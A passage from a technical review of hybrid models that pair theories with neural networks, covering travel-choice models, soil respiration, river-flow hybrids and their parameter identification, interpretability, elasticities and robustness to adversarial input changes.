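| Logit with the true equation | 77% | 6% | 14% | 97.5% |
| Logit without the interaction | 66% | 27% | 27% | 34% |
| Hybrid, all inputs to both parts | 75% | 60% | 74% | 25.5% |
| L-MNL, separate inputs | 76% | 7% | 15% | 95% |

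The two hybrids differ by one point in accuracy, but the errors in their coefficients differ by a factor of five or more. The shared-input hybrid was also less trustworthy than the logit model it was meant to improve. In the logit model without the interaction, the missing term becomes part of the random variation. The logit formula fixes the size of that variation, so all the coefficients shrink by about the same factor. The ratio of two coefficients, such as the money value of travel time, therefore changes much less. Its average error was 16%, while the error in the shared-input hybrid was 460%.

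Giving the theory and the network separate inputs helps less when those inputs are correlated. If long trips are also expensive, a network that receives the cost also receives some information about the time. Sifringer and colleagues replaced q with a variable correlated with p. L-MNL was practically as good as the logit with the true equation up to a correlation of 0.4, and still better than the misspecified logits up to 0.8. The coefficients were stable when the network had 10 to 100 hidden units, but smaller networks missed the interaction and very large ones overfitted, which distorted the coefficients again.

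They also applied L-MNL to a Swiss survey about a proposed underground magnetic train, with travel time, cost and frequency in the logit part and the other variables in the network. Going by the fitted coefficients, a minute of travel time is worth 1.93 francs in their plain logit model and 1.06 francs in L-MNL. (Their table of values of time lists the inverse ratios, 0.52 and 0.94.) On the test data, the geometric mean of the probability given to the chosen option was 45% for the logit model and 54% for L-MNL. This better prediction is a reason to prefer L-MNL's estimate, but the true value is unknown.

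Under this condition, the network cannot correct a theory that misspecifies the effect of its own inputs. In the example with θx, x is the only input, so the network would receive nothing. The hybrid would return θ = 2.375 and could not fit the curve. L-MNL also rules out any interaction between the two sets of inputs, such as richer travellers caring more about time, unless the modeller writes it into the logit part.

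The same idea explains why another of Sheneman's hybrids worked better than the pendulum hybrid. The theory described how heat spreads along a rod, and the missing term was a heat source that depended only on position. Two versions of the hybrid recovered the diffusion constant as 0.00958 and 0.00997, against a true value of 0.01. A term that depends only on position can't imitate the spreading, which depends on the temperature. Similarly, in the pendulum hybrid, a network that received the speed but not the angle could not have learned the gravity term.

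### Double machine learning

Often the theory's input and the network's inputs are correlated and the modeller cannot avoid it. Soils and plants release more carbon dioxide on warm days, and warm days also tend to be sunny and dry. Earth scientists describe the effect of temperature t with the Q₁₀ model,

respiration = base rate(z) × Q₁₀^((t − t_ref)/10)

where z stands for the other conditions and Q₁₀ is the factor by which respiration rises with 10 degrees of warming. A network can supply the base rate. Taking logarithms turns this into an additive hybrid in which ln(Q₁₀)/10 is the slope on temperature.

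*Causal hybrid modeling with double machine learning* (2024) estimates Q₁₀ with a method from causal statistics:

1. Train a learner to predict the logarithm of respiration from z, and keep its errors on data it has not seen.
2. Train another learner to predict temperature from z, and keep its errors in the same way.
3. Regress the errors from step 1 on those from step 2. The slope is the estimate.

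If days that are 2 degrees warmer than predicted from z also have a log respiration 0.08 higher than predicted, the slope is 0.04 per degree and Q₁₀ is e^0.4, or about 1.5.

The procedure also reduces regularisation bias. In joint training, a penalty that keeps the network smooth can stop it from learning the full effect of sunshine. The fit then attributes the rest to Q₁₀, because sunny days are warm. With this procedure, both learners can be somewhat wrong and the estimate can still be close, because its bias is roughly the product of their errors. In the Q₁₀ experiments, the method estimated the parameter better than training everything as one deep network. It also worked for splitting measured carbon fluxes into their components, where the effect varies with conditions.

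The method requires the modeller to state which variables cause which. If z includes soil moisture and warm weather dries the soil, step 1 removes part of the effect of temperature. The method also needs variation in t that z cannot predict. In the example with θx, the network's only input is x, so the learner in step 2 predicts x perfectly. That leaves nothing to regress on, and the method gives no answer rather than a false one. If there were other inputs that varied independently of x, the method would give θ = 2.5, the average slope of the true curve between 0 and 1.

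### Flat minima

All of these remedies depend on where the network sits in the model. Takeishi looked for one that also works when a network transforms the theory's output, for instance by turning a simulated pendulum angle into an image. The idea is that a wrong θ forces the network to compensate with finely tuned weights, so that a small change in them raises the loss steeply. With a good θ, the network's task is simple and the loss stays low around the solution. Takeishi therefore adapts sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that other researchers developed to make networks generalise better. Each training step works as follows:

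1. Find the direction in which a change to the network's weights raises the loss fastest, and move the weights a small distance that way.
2. Compute the gradients for both θ and the weights at this worse point.
3. Return to the original point and apply those gradients there.

The first step changes only the weights. A loss that is flat in θ would be a problem because the data would then not determine θ.

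Takeishi compared this with plain training and with a penalty on how much the network changes the theory's prediction. The errors in θ were:

| Task | Plain training | Penalty on the network's contribution | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, measured angles | 0.020 | 0.0004 | 0.004 |
| Pendulum, images | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Real wind tunnel | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

In the wind tunnel, where the reference value of θ comes from the researchers who published the data, plain training had an error in θ about 30 times that of sharpness-aware training. Its prediction error was only 4% higher, so a modeller who looked only at predictions would hardly have noticed the error in θ. On the pendulum with measured angles, the penalty gave the best estimate of the parameter but a prediction error about five times that of the other methods, because it restricted the network too strongly.

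The method does not guarantee a correct θ. Rescaling the layers of a network can make its loss look flatter or sharper without changing any prediction, so flatness is an imperfect measure of simplicity. In the example with θx, it is unclear which value the method would give. The correction has a shorter formula at θ = 2, where it is 0.5x², but it is about four times smaller at θ = 2.375, and a network may be able to fit that smaller correction with less finely tuned weights.

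### Checking recovery against a planted truth

The true parameters are usually unknown in real data, so researchers test a method on simulated data with parameters they have planted themselves. AllotNet, a model of how people would share scarce aid, went through an unusually large test of this kind. Nowak fixed a synthetic population in advance, with hidden moral types, regional groups and deliberate biases, and generated 104 million responses with the same code that runs the real questionnaire. AllotNet was trained without access to the planted values, and it passed all sixteen checks that Nowak had specified beforehand.

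The model ranked all seven ethical criteria correctly. It also assigned people to the hidden types with an adjusted Rand index of 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nowak concedes that two of the checks are weaker than their titles suggest. The ranking check also does not measure the sizes of the weights, so a model that halved every weight would pass it. Recovery is also much easier from so many responses than from the far smaller real study. For that study, Nowak has registered a conventional statistical model as the comparison.

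A simulation with a planted truth is only informative if that truth can violate the method's assumption. Rügamer and colleagues did not test this in their simulations, but Sifringer and colleagues did, by making the inputs correlated. A useful test of a residual hybrid would plant a missing term that resembles the theory, as 0.5x² resembles 2x, and would use as many observations as the real study has. The modeller should also start training from several values of θ. If the fits are equally good but the final values differ, the data and the training rule do not determine the parameter. If the final values agree, the parameter is unique, but it may still be wrong, such as 2.375 instead of 2.

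### Prior knowledge about what the theory misses

Even when a method gives a unique value for a physical parameter, finding the true value requires information from outside the data. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan argued this in *Learning about physical parameters* (2014), a study of the discrepancy term that Kennedy and O'Hagan had added to computer models. In a simple example, ignoring the discrepancy gave a biased and overconfident estimate of the parameter. Adding a flexible discrepancy term made the predictions correct within the range of the data, but they recovered the true parameter only with realistic prior knowledge about the discrepancy.

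In the running example, suppose a physicist knows that the missing effect never lowers y. The correction (2 − θ)x + 0.5x² must then be at least zero everywhere, which rules out every θ above 2. Among the remaining values, the true value, θ = 2, gives the smallest correction. Knowing that the missing effect vanishes faster than x near zero would also give θ = 2, since the slope of the curve at zero is 2.

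A false assumption can determine θ just as a true one can. If the physicist wrongly believed that the missing effect never raises y, θ would have to be at least 2.5, and choosing the smallest correction would give exactly 2.5. The hybrid would still fit perfectly, so the physicist could not detect the mistake from the data. Takeishi accepts this for hybrid models in general, and writes that what counts as the correct parameter depends on one's beliefs about how the data arose.

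A researcher can at least report how uncertain the data leave the parameter. Villarraga and Daziano (2025), in *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice*, warn that two networks fitted to a typical travel survey of a few thousand answers can predict equally well but imply contradictory economic conclusions. They therefore add random noise to the training steps to generate many plausible sets of weights. From these they compute an interval for quantities such as the value of travel time. The interval still depends on prior assumptions about the weights, and their model falls back on behavioural theory when data are scarce.

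When a parameter has a physical meaning, the best remedy may be to measure it separately. A physicist can measure the pendulum's length with a ruler, fix g/L at 9.81, and leave the network to learn only the friction.

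## What can be read from a hybrid

Planners usually look at a choice model's parameters to find out how a change in fare or travel time would affect bus ridership. A hybrid can predict today's choices well and still give strange results for such a change.

### Elasticities

An elasticity is the percentage change in an option's probability when one input rises by 1%. In a logit model with a fare coefficient β, a fare c and a bus probability P, the elasticities with respect to the bus fare are

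bus: β × c × (1 − P)
every other option: −β × c × P

With β = −0.5 per dollar, a bus fare of $2 and P = 0.2, a 1% higher fare lowers the probability of choosing the bus by 0.8% and raises the probability of every other option by 0.2%. The percentage increase is always the same for all the other options because the logit model keeps the ratios between their probabilities fixed when the bus fare changes.

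Wang, Mo and Zhao computed elasticities for the Singapore survey with a logit model, a network and the hybrid with δ = 0.008. The table shows the average effect of a 1% higher bus fare on the probability of each option:

| Option | Logit | Network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | −0.58% | −1.84% | −0.94% |
| Walking | +0.15% | −0.56% | −0.26% |
| Ride sharing | +0.15% | −0.19% | −0.02% |
| Driving | +0.15% | +0.74% | +0.42% |
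| Self-driving car | +0.15% | +1.51% | +0.35% |

All three models predict that fewer people take the bus when the fare rises. The network's estimate of this effect is three times the logit model's, and the hybrid's lies between them. But the network and the hybrid also predict that fewer people walk when the bus fare rises, which makes little sense. Distance is a probable cause. Long trips have higher fares and are too far to walk, so a network that computes the score of walking from all the inputs can learn to treat a high bus fare as a sign of a long trip. This cannot happen in the logit model, because the fare appears only in the utility of the bus.

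The bus fare is one of several such cases. The study reports 36 effects of one option's time or cost on another option, all of which should be positive. Nine are negative in the network and seven in the hybrid, though the hybrid's are smaller, with the largest at −0.34 compared with −0.83 in the network.

Wang, Mo and Zhao nevertheless rate the hybrid as more interpretable than either of its parts, in the sense that it describes real choices better. They argue that the hybrid's utility has a richer shape than the logit model's and a more regular one than the network's, which at first rises with the bus fare. They concede that this rating depends on the definition. If an interpretable model is one that a person can follow in their head, the hybrid can hardly be more interpretable than a plain logit model. They consider that definition misleading, because it would make a model that always returned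 zero the most interpretable.

Their own definition does not clearly favour the hybrid over the logit model either. A model's expected cross-entropy on new data equals that of the true probabilities plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. A lower test cross-entropy therefore indicates a model closer to the truth. It was 1.254 for the logit model, 1.237 for the three-layer hybrid and 2.861 for the network. The hybrid is at best slightly closer to the truth than the logit model, and the logit model has no elasticities with the wrong sign. The claim that the hybrid is easier to interpret than the network has much better support.

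### Constraining the direction of effects

Networks produce implausible effects on many travel data sets. A common test is the value of time, the effect of an extra hour on an option's probability divided by the effect of an extra dollar. It should be positive, because both make an option less attractive. On data from New York, Villarraga and Daziano found that ordinary networks gave a significant share of negative values, although one predicted about as well as their own model. In *Designing Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Discrete Choice with Network Effects* (2025), a general-purpose network had a negative median value for both car and transit, while a standard logit model gave $12.64. *DeepLogit* (2025) reports two networks in which a longer ride makes trips under 40 minutes more attractive.

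One remedy is to require that certain effects have the right sign. Haj Yahia, Mansour and Toledo (2023), in *Incorporating Domain Knowledge in Deep Neural Networks for Discrete Choice Models*, add a penalty to the training loss. They generate pairs of artificial travellers who differ only in one input, such as the train fare, and penalise the network whenever the change in a probability goes the wrong way:

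penalty = sum over pairs of max(0, [P(train | higher fare) − P(train | lower fare)] / fare difference)

The pairs need no recorded choices, so the modeller can also place them at fares outside the observed range. Raising an option's fare or travel time must lower its probability and raise the probabilities of the others. With three options and two inputs each, this gives 18 constraints.

They tested the method on 7,778 answers to the Swiss survey about an underground magnetic train, using two kinds of network, each with and without the constraints. One was fully connected, and the other computes each option's utility from that option's own attributes.

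| Model | Test choices predicted correctly | Negative values of time (train) | Negative values of time (car) | Median value of time (train, francs per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 66.1% | 0% | 0% | 101 |
| Fully connected network | 70.1% | 24.7% | 28.0% | 14 |
| The same, constrained | 69.1% | 0% | 0% | 25 |
| Network with separate utilities | 69.4% | 4.0% | 5.4% | 65 |
| The same, constrained | 67.8% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 63 |

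The constraints removed the fully connected network's negative values and lowered its test accuracy by one point, which is within sampling error for a test set of about 1,560 answers. They also reduced overfitting. The unconstrained network scored 78.3% on the training data and 70.1% on the test data, while the constrained network scored 69.1% on both.

Models that give an effect the correct sign can still differ widely in its size. The median value of an hour on the train ranges from 25 to 101 francs in the three models that have few or no negative values, a difference that can decide whether a rail project passes a cost-benefit test. The constrained network with separate utilities also gives a mean value of time for the car of 2,747 francs per hour, against a median of 107, because dividing by a cost effect close to zero produces enormous values. In the journal version, which has the same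 title, Haj-Yahia, Mansour and Toledo (2025) add a test on simulated data and again find a slightly worse fit, better generalisation and no implausible values of time.

A penalty makes violations rare but cannot exclude them. *DIM* (2025) describes a similar penalty, which measures violations against a straight line and also requires no change to the network. *A unified interpretable choice modelling framework with non-linear utility functions* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2026) instead builds the constraint into the model. It replaces each logit coefficient with a curve learned by gradient boosting and forces the curves for time and cost to slope downwards. In most versions these curves must also flatten out, so that an extra franc matters less on an expensive trip. Each curve depends on one input and has an explicit formula, so a planner can plot the whole utility function. The boosted models predicted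 better than their linear versions in 35 of 36 comparisons across nine types of choice model. For the ordinary logit model, the best version cut the test cross-entropy from 0.812 to 0.791.

These models show that much of a theory's value can lie in a few qualitative rules. They are not residual hybrids, because none contains a fitted theory with a separate correction. A modeller could apply the same penalty to a residual hybrid, which would directly address the walking problem in the Singapore model.

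### Keeping the logit model's trade-offs

A recent hybrid protects the logit model's value of time completely. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees*, take their neural component from a tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on many tables that can predict outcomes in a new table from examples, without further training. The utility of option k is

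Vₖ = logitₖ(x; β) + gₖ(q)

where q is the list of probabilities that the foundation model predicts for this person and g is a small network. They fit β first, with the coefficients of time and cost forced to be negative, then freeze it and train g.

To find the effect of a higher fare, they change the fare in the logit part and keep q at its original value. The correction g then stays the same, so the value of time is exactly β_time / β_cost, as in the logit model. Joint training removes this property, because g can learn the effect of cost from q. In their experiments, joint training shrank the cost coefficient by a factor of about 3 to 4 on the two transport data sets, and the value of time on the Swiss survey fell from 92 francs per hour to between 66 and 74.

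The foundation models needed such a safeguard. On data from a survey about wearable devices, a model called Mitra responded to a higher price by lowering the predicted probability of choosing a device in only 46% of test cases, and one called TabPFN did so in 41%. When the researchers raised the price of one device by 10%, TabPFN increased the device's predicted market share by 4.4 points, while the logit model reduced it by 4.8 points.

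The shares of choices that each model predicted correctly for people who were not in the training data were:

| Model | Swiss train survey | London trips | Wearable devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 64.8% | 71.7% | 62.8% |
| Mitra alone | 69.8% | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| Hybrid with Mitra | 70.5% | 73.2% | 66.1% |

The hybrid keeps most of the foundation model's accuracy. The study also shows how much a careless split of the data can overstate a model's accuracy. Each Swiss respondent answered nine questions, so splitting the answers at random can put the same person's answers in both the training and test data. With that split, the hybrid with Mitra beat the logit model by 12.6 points. On new respondents, it led by 5.7 points.

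The guarantee depends on holding the foundation model's prediction q for each traveller fixed when a planner raises the fare, although that prediction should change too. The response to the new fare therefore comes entirely from the logit model's coefficients, and the network improves only the description of choices under current conditions. When Wang, Sun and colleagues recomputed q after a 10% price rise, the predicted responses on the Swiss survey became 2.6 to 8.3 times as large and the value of time changed. In London, the hybrid then usually predicted that more people would drive if driving cost more. If the logit model is misspecified, the hybrid's value of time is also wrong, and no amount of data corrects it.

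A coefficient with a plausible sign and size may still not give the response to a policy. In *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling*, Yun, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that if people with higher incomes buy more cars, a model that raises income but holds car ownership fixed leaves out part of the effect on travel. They therefore learn a graph of how travellers' attributes depend on each other, and pass a change in one attribute on to the others before computing the new choices. Logit models and neural networks don't do this on their own, so a hybrid of the two doesn't either.

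### A river model with daily parameters

Hydrologists also hope that a hybrid can estimate quantities it was not trained to predict. A bucket model tracks the water in the soil, so a hybrid that contains one also estimates soil moisture, even if its training data include only river flow. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues tested whether that estimate still represents soil moisture.

In their hybrid, an LSTM reads the past year's weather and sets all eight parameters of the Simple Hydrological Model for each day. The river model then computes the flow. To measure accuracy, they use the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

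NSE = 1 − [sum of (observed − predicted)²] / [sum of (observed − average observed)²]

A perfect model has a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) of 1, and a model that always predicts the river's average flow has an NSE of 0. If the observed flows are 2, 4 and 6 millimetres and the predictions are 3, 4 and 5, the NSE is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

They also built two hybrids with deliberately poor theories. One had a single bucket with two parameters. The other, which they call "NonSense", sent rain first into the slow groundwater store, then into a faster store and only at the end into the soil. The table gives medians over 669 British catchments. The last column is the correlation between the hybrid's soil moisture and that of ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past land conditions:

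| Theory | NSE, theory alone | NSE, hybrid | Soil moisture correlation, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Hydrological Model | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Absurd model | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The LSTM without any theory scored 0.87. The scores of the three theories differ by up to 0.25 when used alone, but those of their hybrids differ by at most 0.06, and the hybrid with the one-bucket theory beat the hybrid with the sound theory. Even the hybrid with the absurd theory predicted flow better than the sound theory alone in 60% of the catchments.

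The single bucket shows how this is possible. Its outflow is storage / k, and the network may choose any k between 1 and 500 days. With 100 millimetres stored, k = 5 gives a flow of 20 millimetres and k = 100 gives 1 millimetre. By changing k every day, the network can produce almost any flow, as long as the bucket holds enough water. k then no longer describes how quickly a catchment drains.

The hybrid reaches a correlation of 0.86 for soil moisture, but so does the sound model without a network, and the absurd model reaches 0.85. Soil gets wetter after rain and drier in warm weather, and all the models receive rain and potential evaporation as inputs. A high correlation with a variable the hybrid was not trained on is therefore weak evidence that the theory inside it still works as intended.

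Soil moisture can also be read from the internal memory of a plain LSTM. Lees and colleagues had earlier trained a small extra model, called a probe, to do this, and it reached a correlation of 0.90. Unlike the hybrid, the probe needs some soil moisture data for training, but it can be as simple as a linear regression. The hybrid was worse than the LSTM mainly in catchments with poor weather data, because its river model, unlike the LSTM, cannot make up for rain that the gauges missed. The hybrid had an NSE below zero in 44 catchments, and the LSTM did in 3.

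The daily parameters also give some information. In one catchment, the parameters that control the soil store rose and fell with the seasons, which a hydrologist can explain. In another, they changed sharply from day to day, and the hybrid's NSE rose from 0.73 to 0.90. There the network was probably making up for processes that the river model lacks. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues conclude that the network partially compromises the theory's interpretability.

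### Measuring how much the network compensates

Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, turn this observation into a number. If the theory were perfect, its parameters would be constants and the network would have nothing to adjust. The more the theory is wrong, the more the network has to vary. They measure this variation with entropy, which for a quantity with probability density p is

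H = −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx

A quantity spread evenly over a range of width 1 has an entropy of ln 1 = 0, and one spread over a range of width 0.1 has an entropy of ln 0.1 ≈ −2.3. Lower values mean less variation. The entropies of independent quantities add up.

Measuring the entropy of the parameters would put models with few parameters at a disadvantage. Three parameters that each vary over a width of 0.1 have a total entropy of −6.9. Adding a useless fourth parameter that varies over a width of only 0.001 lowers the total to −13.8, although the theory has not improved. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore measure the entropy of the LSTM's hidden states, the numbers between −1 and 1 from which it computes its output each day. Every LSTM in a comparison has the same number of hidden states. The benchmark is a plain LSTM with no theory, and a theory that makes the task easier should give a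 lower entropy than this benchmark.

They first tested the method on river flows simulated with a known model, a single store with three constant parameters. When the hybrid contained that same model, the LSTM kept the parameters almost constant at their true values and had the lowest entropy. When the hybrid contained the wrong equations, it still fitted the flows almost perfectly, but the parameters varied with the weather and the LSTM's entropy was higher than that of the plain LSTM. A theory with one unnecessary parameter did well because the LSTM set that parameter to zero. All these hybrids had nearly the same NSE, so the right theory could not be identified from accuracy alone.

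The researchers retrained the earlier study's models on real data from 671 British catchments. The plain LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91% of the catchments. Its median entropy was −151, compared with −128 for the absurd hybrid, −113 for the hybrid with the sound model and −111 for the single bucket. The sound model gave the lowest entropy in only 8 catchments. The theories therefore made the LSTM's task harder in most catchments.

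The researchers found out why the absurd model did well by plotting the parameters for one catchment. The model's soil store overflows when it is full, and the overflow becomes river flow at once. The LSTM kept the store's capacity close to its current content, so new water ran straight through. It also held the content of the groundwater store nearly constant, so the model behaved much like a single store with a delay. The LSTM did something similar to the sound model in this catchment, leaving the groundwater store unused and sending most of the water through the fast store. This could not be seen from the predicted flow, because the sound model was already accurate there without a network.

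A low entropy therefore does not prove that the hybrid follows its theory. The LSTM can alter a flexible but wrong model more easily than a reasonable but rigid one. When the researchers let the LSTM change only one of the sound model's eight parameters, accuracy improved only slightly over constant parameters. Yet the entropy was higher than when all eight could change, because the LSTM had to make every correction through one parameter. Entropy is also hard to compare between models that differ in accuracy, and the researchers acknowledge that their models did not perform equally across all catchments.

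The entropy also depends on the scale of the hidden states. If all 64 states varied over a range 30% narrower, the entropy would fall by 64 × ln(1/0.7), or about 23, even if they carried the same information. That is as large as the median gap between the plain LSTM and the absurd hybrid. The two models have different output layers, so their hidden states may well use different ranges. Scaling each state to the same spread before measuring the entropy would test whether this explains the gap.

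The method also applies when an LSTM receives the theory's output as an input. The absurd model's output lowered the entropy in close to 80% of the catchments, more often than the sensible models' outputs did. In a conference summary, *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored?*, Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026) call it "risky at best" to claim that a hybrid is interpretable because it contains prescribed physical constraints.

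Two of these checks require no entropy calculation. A modeller can plot the theory's parameters over time and look for values that jump or stores that never change. A modeller can also repeat the experiment with a deliberately wrong theory. If the wrong theory does equally well on some test, that test gives no evidence about whether the right theory contributes to the hybrid's results.

### Using the residual to improve the theory

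A hybrid can also help researchers find a better theory, which may then replace the hybrid. With noisy data, the cases that a theory predicts worst are often just unlucky samples, so they are a poor guide to its flaws. Suppose 25 people answer each of 10,000 questions, and on each question 70% of the population would choose option A. The standard error of the observed share is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 25) = 0.09. Even if the theory predicted exactly 70%, it would miss the observed share by about a third on the unluckiest question. A real error of 0.1 would be hard to pick out among such misses.

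Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) propose a solution in *Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*. With enough data, a network's predictions are closer to the true shares than the observed shares are, because the network averages over many similar questions. Researchers should therefore compare the theory with the network instead of with the raw data:

1. Train a network on the whole data set and fit the theory to the same data.
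2. Find the cases where the two predictions differ most.
3. Look for what these cases have in common and add it to the theory.
4. Refit the theory and repeat until the remaining gap is small.
5. Test the new effects in a separate experiment.

One study compared a handcrafted theory with a neural network on data from the Moral Machine, a website where people decided which of two groups a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The theory initially scored each group by adding up the values of its members. The comparison led the researchers to add moral principles, for example about cases where the two groups differ in age or sex. It also suggested three specific effects, including that people value the lives of criminals less, and the researchers confirmed all three in new data.

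Others have used the method on different tasks. In *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023) trained networks on more than 10 million games of a four-in-a-row variant and used them to add three mechanisms to a well-tested model of how people plan moves. Binz and colleagues (2025), who built the language model Centaur, studied how people choose between two products based on expert ratings. Their first theory was that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this theory got wrong, in which people followed a reliable expert against the majority. A theory that weighs both rules together, and can be stated in one sentence, then predicted choices as well as Centaur.

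In a residual hybrid, the network's output estimates the gap between the theory and the truth, so a modeller can plot it against each input. Sequential training is safer for this, because joint training can make the size of the gap arbitrary. The modeller still has to interpret the pattern. In the Singapore hybrid, for example, the network lowers the score of walking when the bus is expensive. Adding that rule to the logit model would be a mistake, but the pattern suggests that the model handles long walks badly, which a term for distance or a curved effect of walking time might fix.

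The river hybrids can be used in the same way. The LSTM reduced the absurd model to roughly one store with a delay, so that structure may be sufficient for that catchment. A hydrologist can fit it with constant parameters and test it without the network. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues describe refining models for particular catchments in this way as a key opportunity for hybrid modelling, although their study does not include this test.

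## Robustness to small changes and to new conditions

A hybrid that is accurate on familiar data may still predict poorly when its inputs change slightly or when conditions differ from those in its training data. The theory can make the hybrid more robust in both cases, but a network that is too flexible can cancel this benefit.

### How the slopes of the two parts combine

The utility in the theory-based residual network of Wang and colleagues is a weighted sum, so its slope with respect to any input x is a weighted sum too:

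∂V/∂x = (1 − δ) × ∂theory/∂x + δ × ∂network/∂x

Suppose that an extra minute on the bus lowers the utility the theory assigns to the bus by 0.02, while the network's slope jumps between −0.5 and +0.5 from one minute to the next. With δ = 0.008, the hybrid's slope stays between −0.024 and −0.016, so a longer ride always makes the bus less attractive. With δ = 0.5, the slope varies between −0.26 and +0.24, and the theory does almost nothing to steady it.

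How steady the hybrid is depends on the product of δ and the network's slope, so a larger network output can offset a small δ. Results from the Singapore survey suggest that this happened. A 1% longer walk lowers the probability of walking by 1.8% in the logit model, 6.3% in the network and 2.5% in the hybrid with δ = 0.008. If the network inside the hybrid were only as steep as the separate network, the weighted sum would be about 1.8%. To reach 2.5%, it must be about 14 times as steep, though this is a rough estimate because the percentages also depend on the probabilities. The hybrid still responds much more like the logit model than like the network.

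### Adversarial attacks on choice models

To find out how much damage a small change can do, researchers look for the worst one. If each input xⱼ changes by a small amount Δⱼ, the loss L changes by about Σⱼ (∂L/∂xⱼ) × Δⱼ. An adversary who may change each input by at most ε does the most harm by moving every input the full distance in the direction that raises the loss:

attacked input = x + ε × sign(∂L/∂x)

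The fast gradient sign method raises the loss by about ε × Σⱼ |∂L/∂xⱼ|, so the increase is largest for models with steep slopes. With 20 inputs, a slope of 0.5 for each and ε = 0.03, the loss rises by about 0.3. Random changes of the same typical size partly cancel, so their effect on the loss averages about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.03 × 0.5 × √20 ≈ 0.07.

In a logit model, the slope of the loss with respect to the bus fare is β × (P − y), where β is the fare coefficient, P is the probability of taking the bus, and y is 1 if the traveller took the bus and 0 otherwise. With β = −0.5 per dollar and P = 0.38, the slope for a traveller who took the bus is +0.31, so the attack raises the fare. The model then gives the bus a lower probability, as it should, although this worsens its test result. A network may have the opposite slope, in which case the attack lowers the fare and the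 network predicts fewer bus riders.

Wang and colleagues attacked their models in this way and with a targeted variant, which picks a wrong option and changes the inputs to make the model more likely to predict it. They also added normally distributed random noise. They had rescaled the inputs to a standard deviation of 1, so ε = 0.03 means 3% of a standard deviation, or 3 cents if the standard deviation of fares is about a dollar.

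The network's 5.2-point lead over the logit model became a large deficit once ε exceeded about 0.03. The logit hybrid and the hyperbolic discounting hybrid also beat their networks under both attacks. The study reports this advantage only over the networks, not over the theories. It also used two simple, untuned network designs, and a stronger weight penalty might have smoothed the networks without any theory.

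Random noise hardly affected any of the models, and they differed only slightly. Errors in a travel survey, such as a misremembered travel time, resemble random noise more than an attack, so a planner who only needs accurate predictions gains little from the hybrid's robustness to attacks. The attacks matter more to a planner who wants elasticities, because elasticities depend on the same slopes that the attacks exploit.

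### Why prospect theory was less robust

Prospect theory was the exception, because its accuracy fell faster under attack than its network's. Wang and colleagues blame the curve that turns a probability p into a decision weight:

π(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

To find its slope, let u = −ln p, so that π = exp(−u^α) and du/dp = −1/p. The chain rule gives

dπ/dp = α × u^(α−1) × π / p

Since 1/p = e^u, this equals α × u^(α−1) × exp(u − u^α). As p approaches zero, u grows without limit. If α is below 1, u grows faster than u^α, so the exponential factor also grows without limit. The factor u^(α−1) shrinks, but far more slowly. The slope is therefore unbounded near p = 0. With α = 0.7, for example:

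| Probability p | Decision weight π(p) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.054 | 2.4 |
| 0.0001 | 0.009 | 32 |

The curve describes how people overrate tiny chances, as lottery players do. It also becomes infinitely steep near certainty, because u^(α−1) grows without limit as u approaches zero.

This explanation works only if the survey included questions with very small or very large probabilities, because the slope of π is still below 1 at p = 0.1. If the survey's gambles had no probabilities below that, the size of the prizes may have mattered more, since the slope of the utility is the slope of π multiplied by the value of the prize.

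The prospect-theory hybrid was about as robust as its network, because its best δ was 0.9 and the theory supplied only a tenth of the sum. (The value of 0.05 given earlier for prospect theory belongs to the discounting hybrid, so the best δ does not rank the three theories in the same order as their completeness scores.) A larger share of theory would probably have made this hybrid less robust, and any theory with steep slopes or jumps carries the same risk. For example, in the route-prediction hybrid, a change of one second on one road can switch the fastest route and change much of the theory's list of ones and zeros.

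### What a correction does outside its training range

A theory applies the same equations under new conditions. A bucket model, for example, conserves water in a 300-millimetre storm just as it does in a 30-millimetre one, and its prediction remains useful if the catchment still works in the same way. A learned correction has no such constraint, so its output beyond the training data depends on the type of model. A network of rectified linear units eventually continues in a straight line, a network that ends in a tanh function levels off, and decision trees repeat their last value.

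Suppose a bucket model is accurate for light rain but predicts 1 millimetre too little flow when 20 millimetres of rain fall and 3 millimetres too little when 30 fall, the most in the training data. The network learns these corrections and extrapolates them linearly, adding 0.2 millimetres for each extra millimetre of rain. Suppose also that the bucket model's true error never exceeds 3 millimetres, because the soil is full after 30 millimetres of rain. In a storm of 150 millimetres, the network adds 3 + 0.2 × 120 = 27 millimetres. The hybrid is then 24 millimetres too high, while the bucket model alone would be 3 millimetres too low.

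Extrapolating the learned correction can also help. In the earlier example, the truth is 2x + 0.5x² and the fitted theory is 2.375x, so at x = 4 the truth is 16 and the theory gives 9.5. A correction learned between 0 and 1 and continued in a straight line adds 2.0, which brings the hybrid to 11.5, closer to the truth. The training data cannot show whether extrapolation will help or hurt.

A modeller can limit the damage. If the correction always lies between −c and +c, as with the c × tanh formula, then

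|hybrid − truth| ≤ |theory − truth| + c

With c = 5, the hybrid's error in the storm would be at most 5 millimetres larger than the bucket model's. The limit also restricts how much a correction can help. In a simulation, it applies only to each step, so errors can still add up, as when NeuralGCM drifted in runs with oceans 4 K warmer than today's.

### Faster flights with a quadrotor

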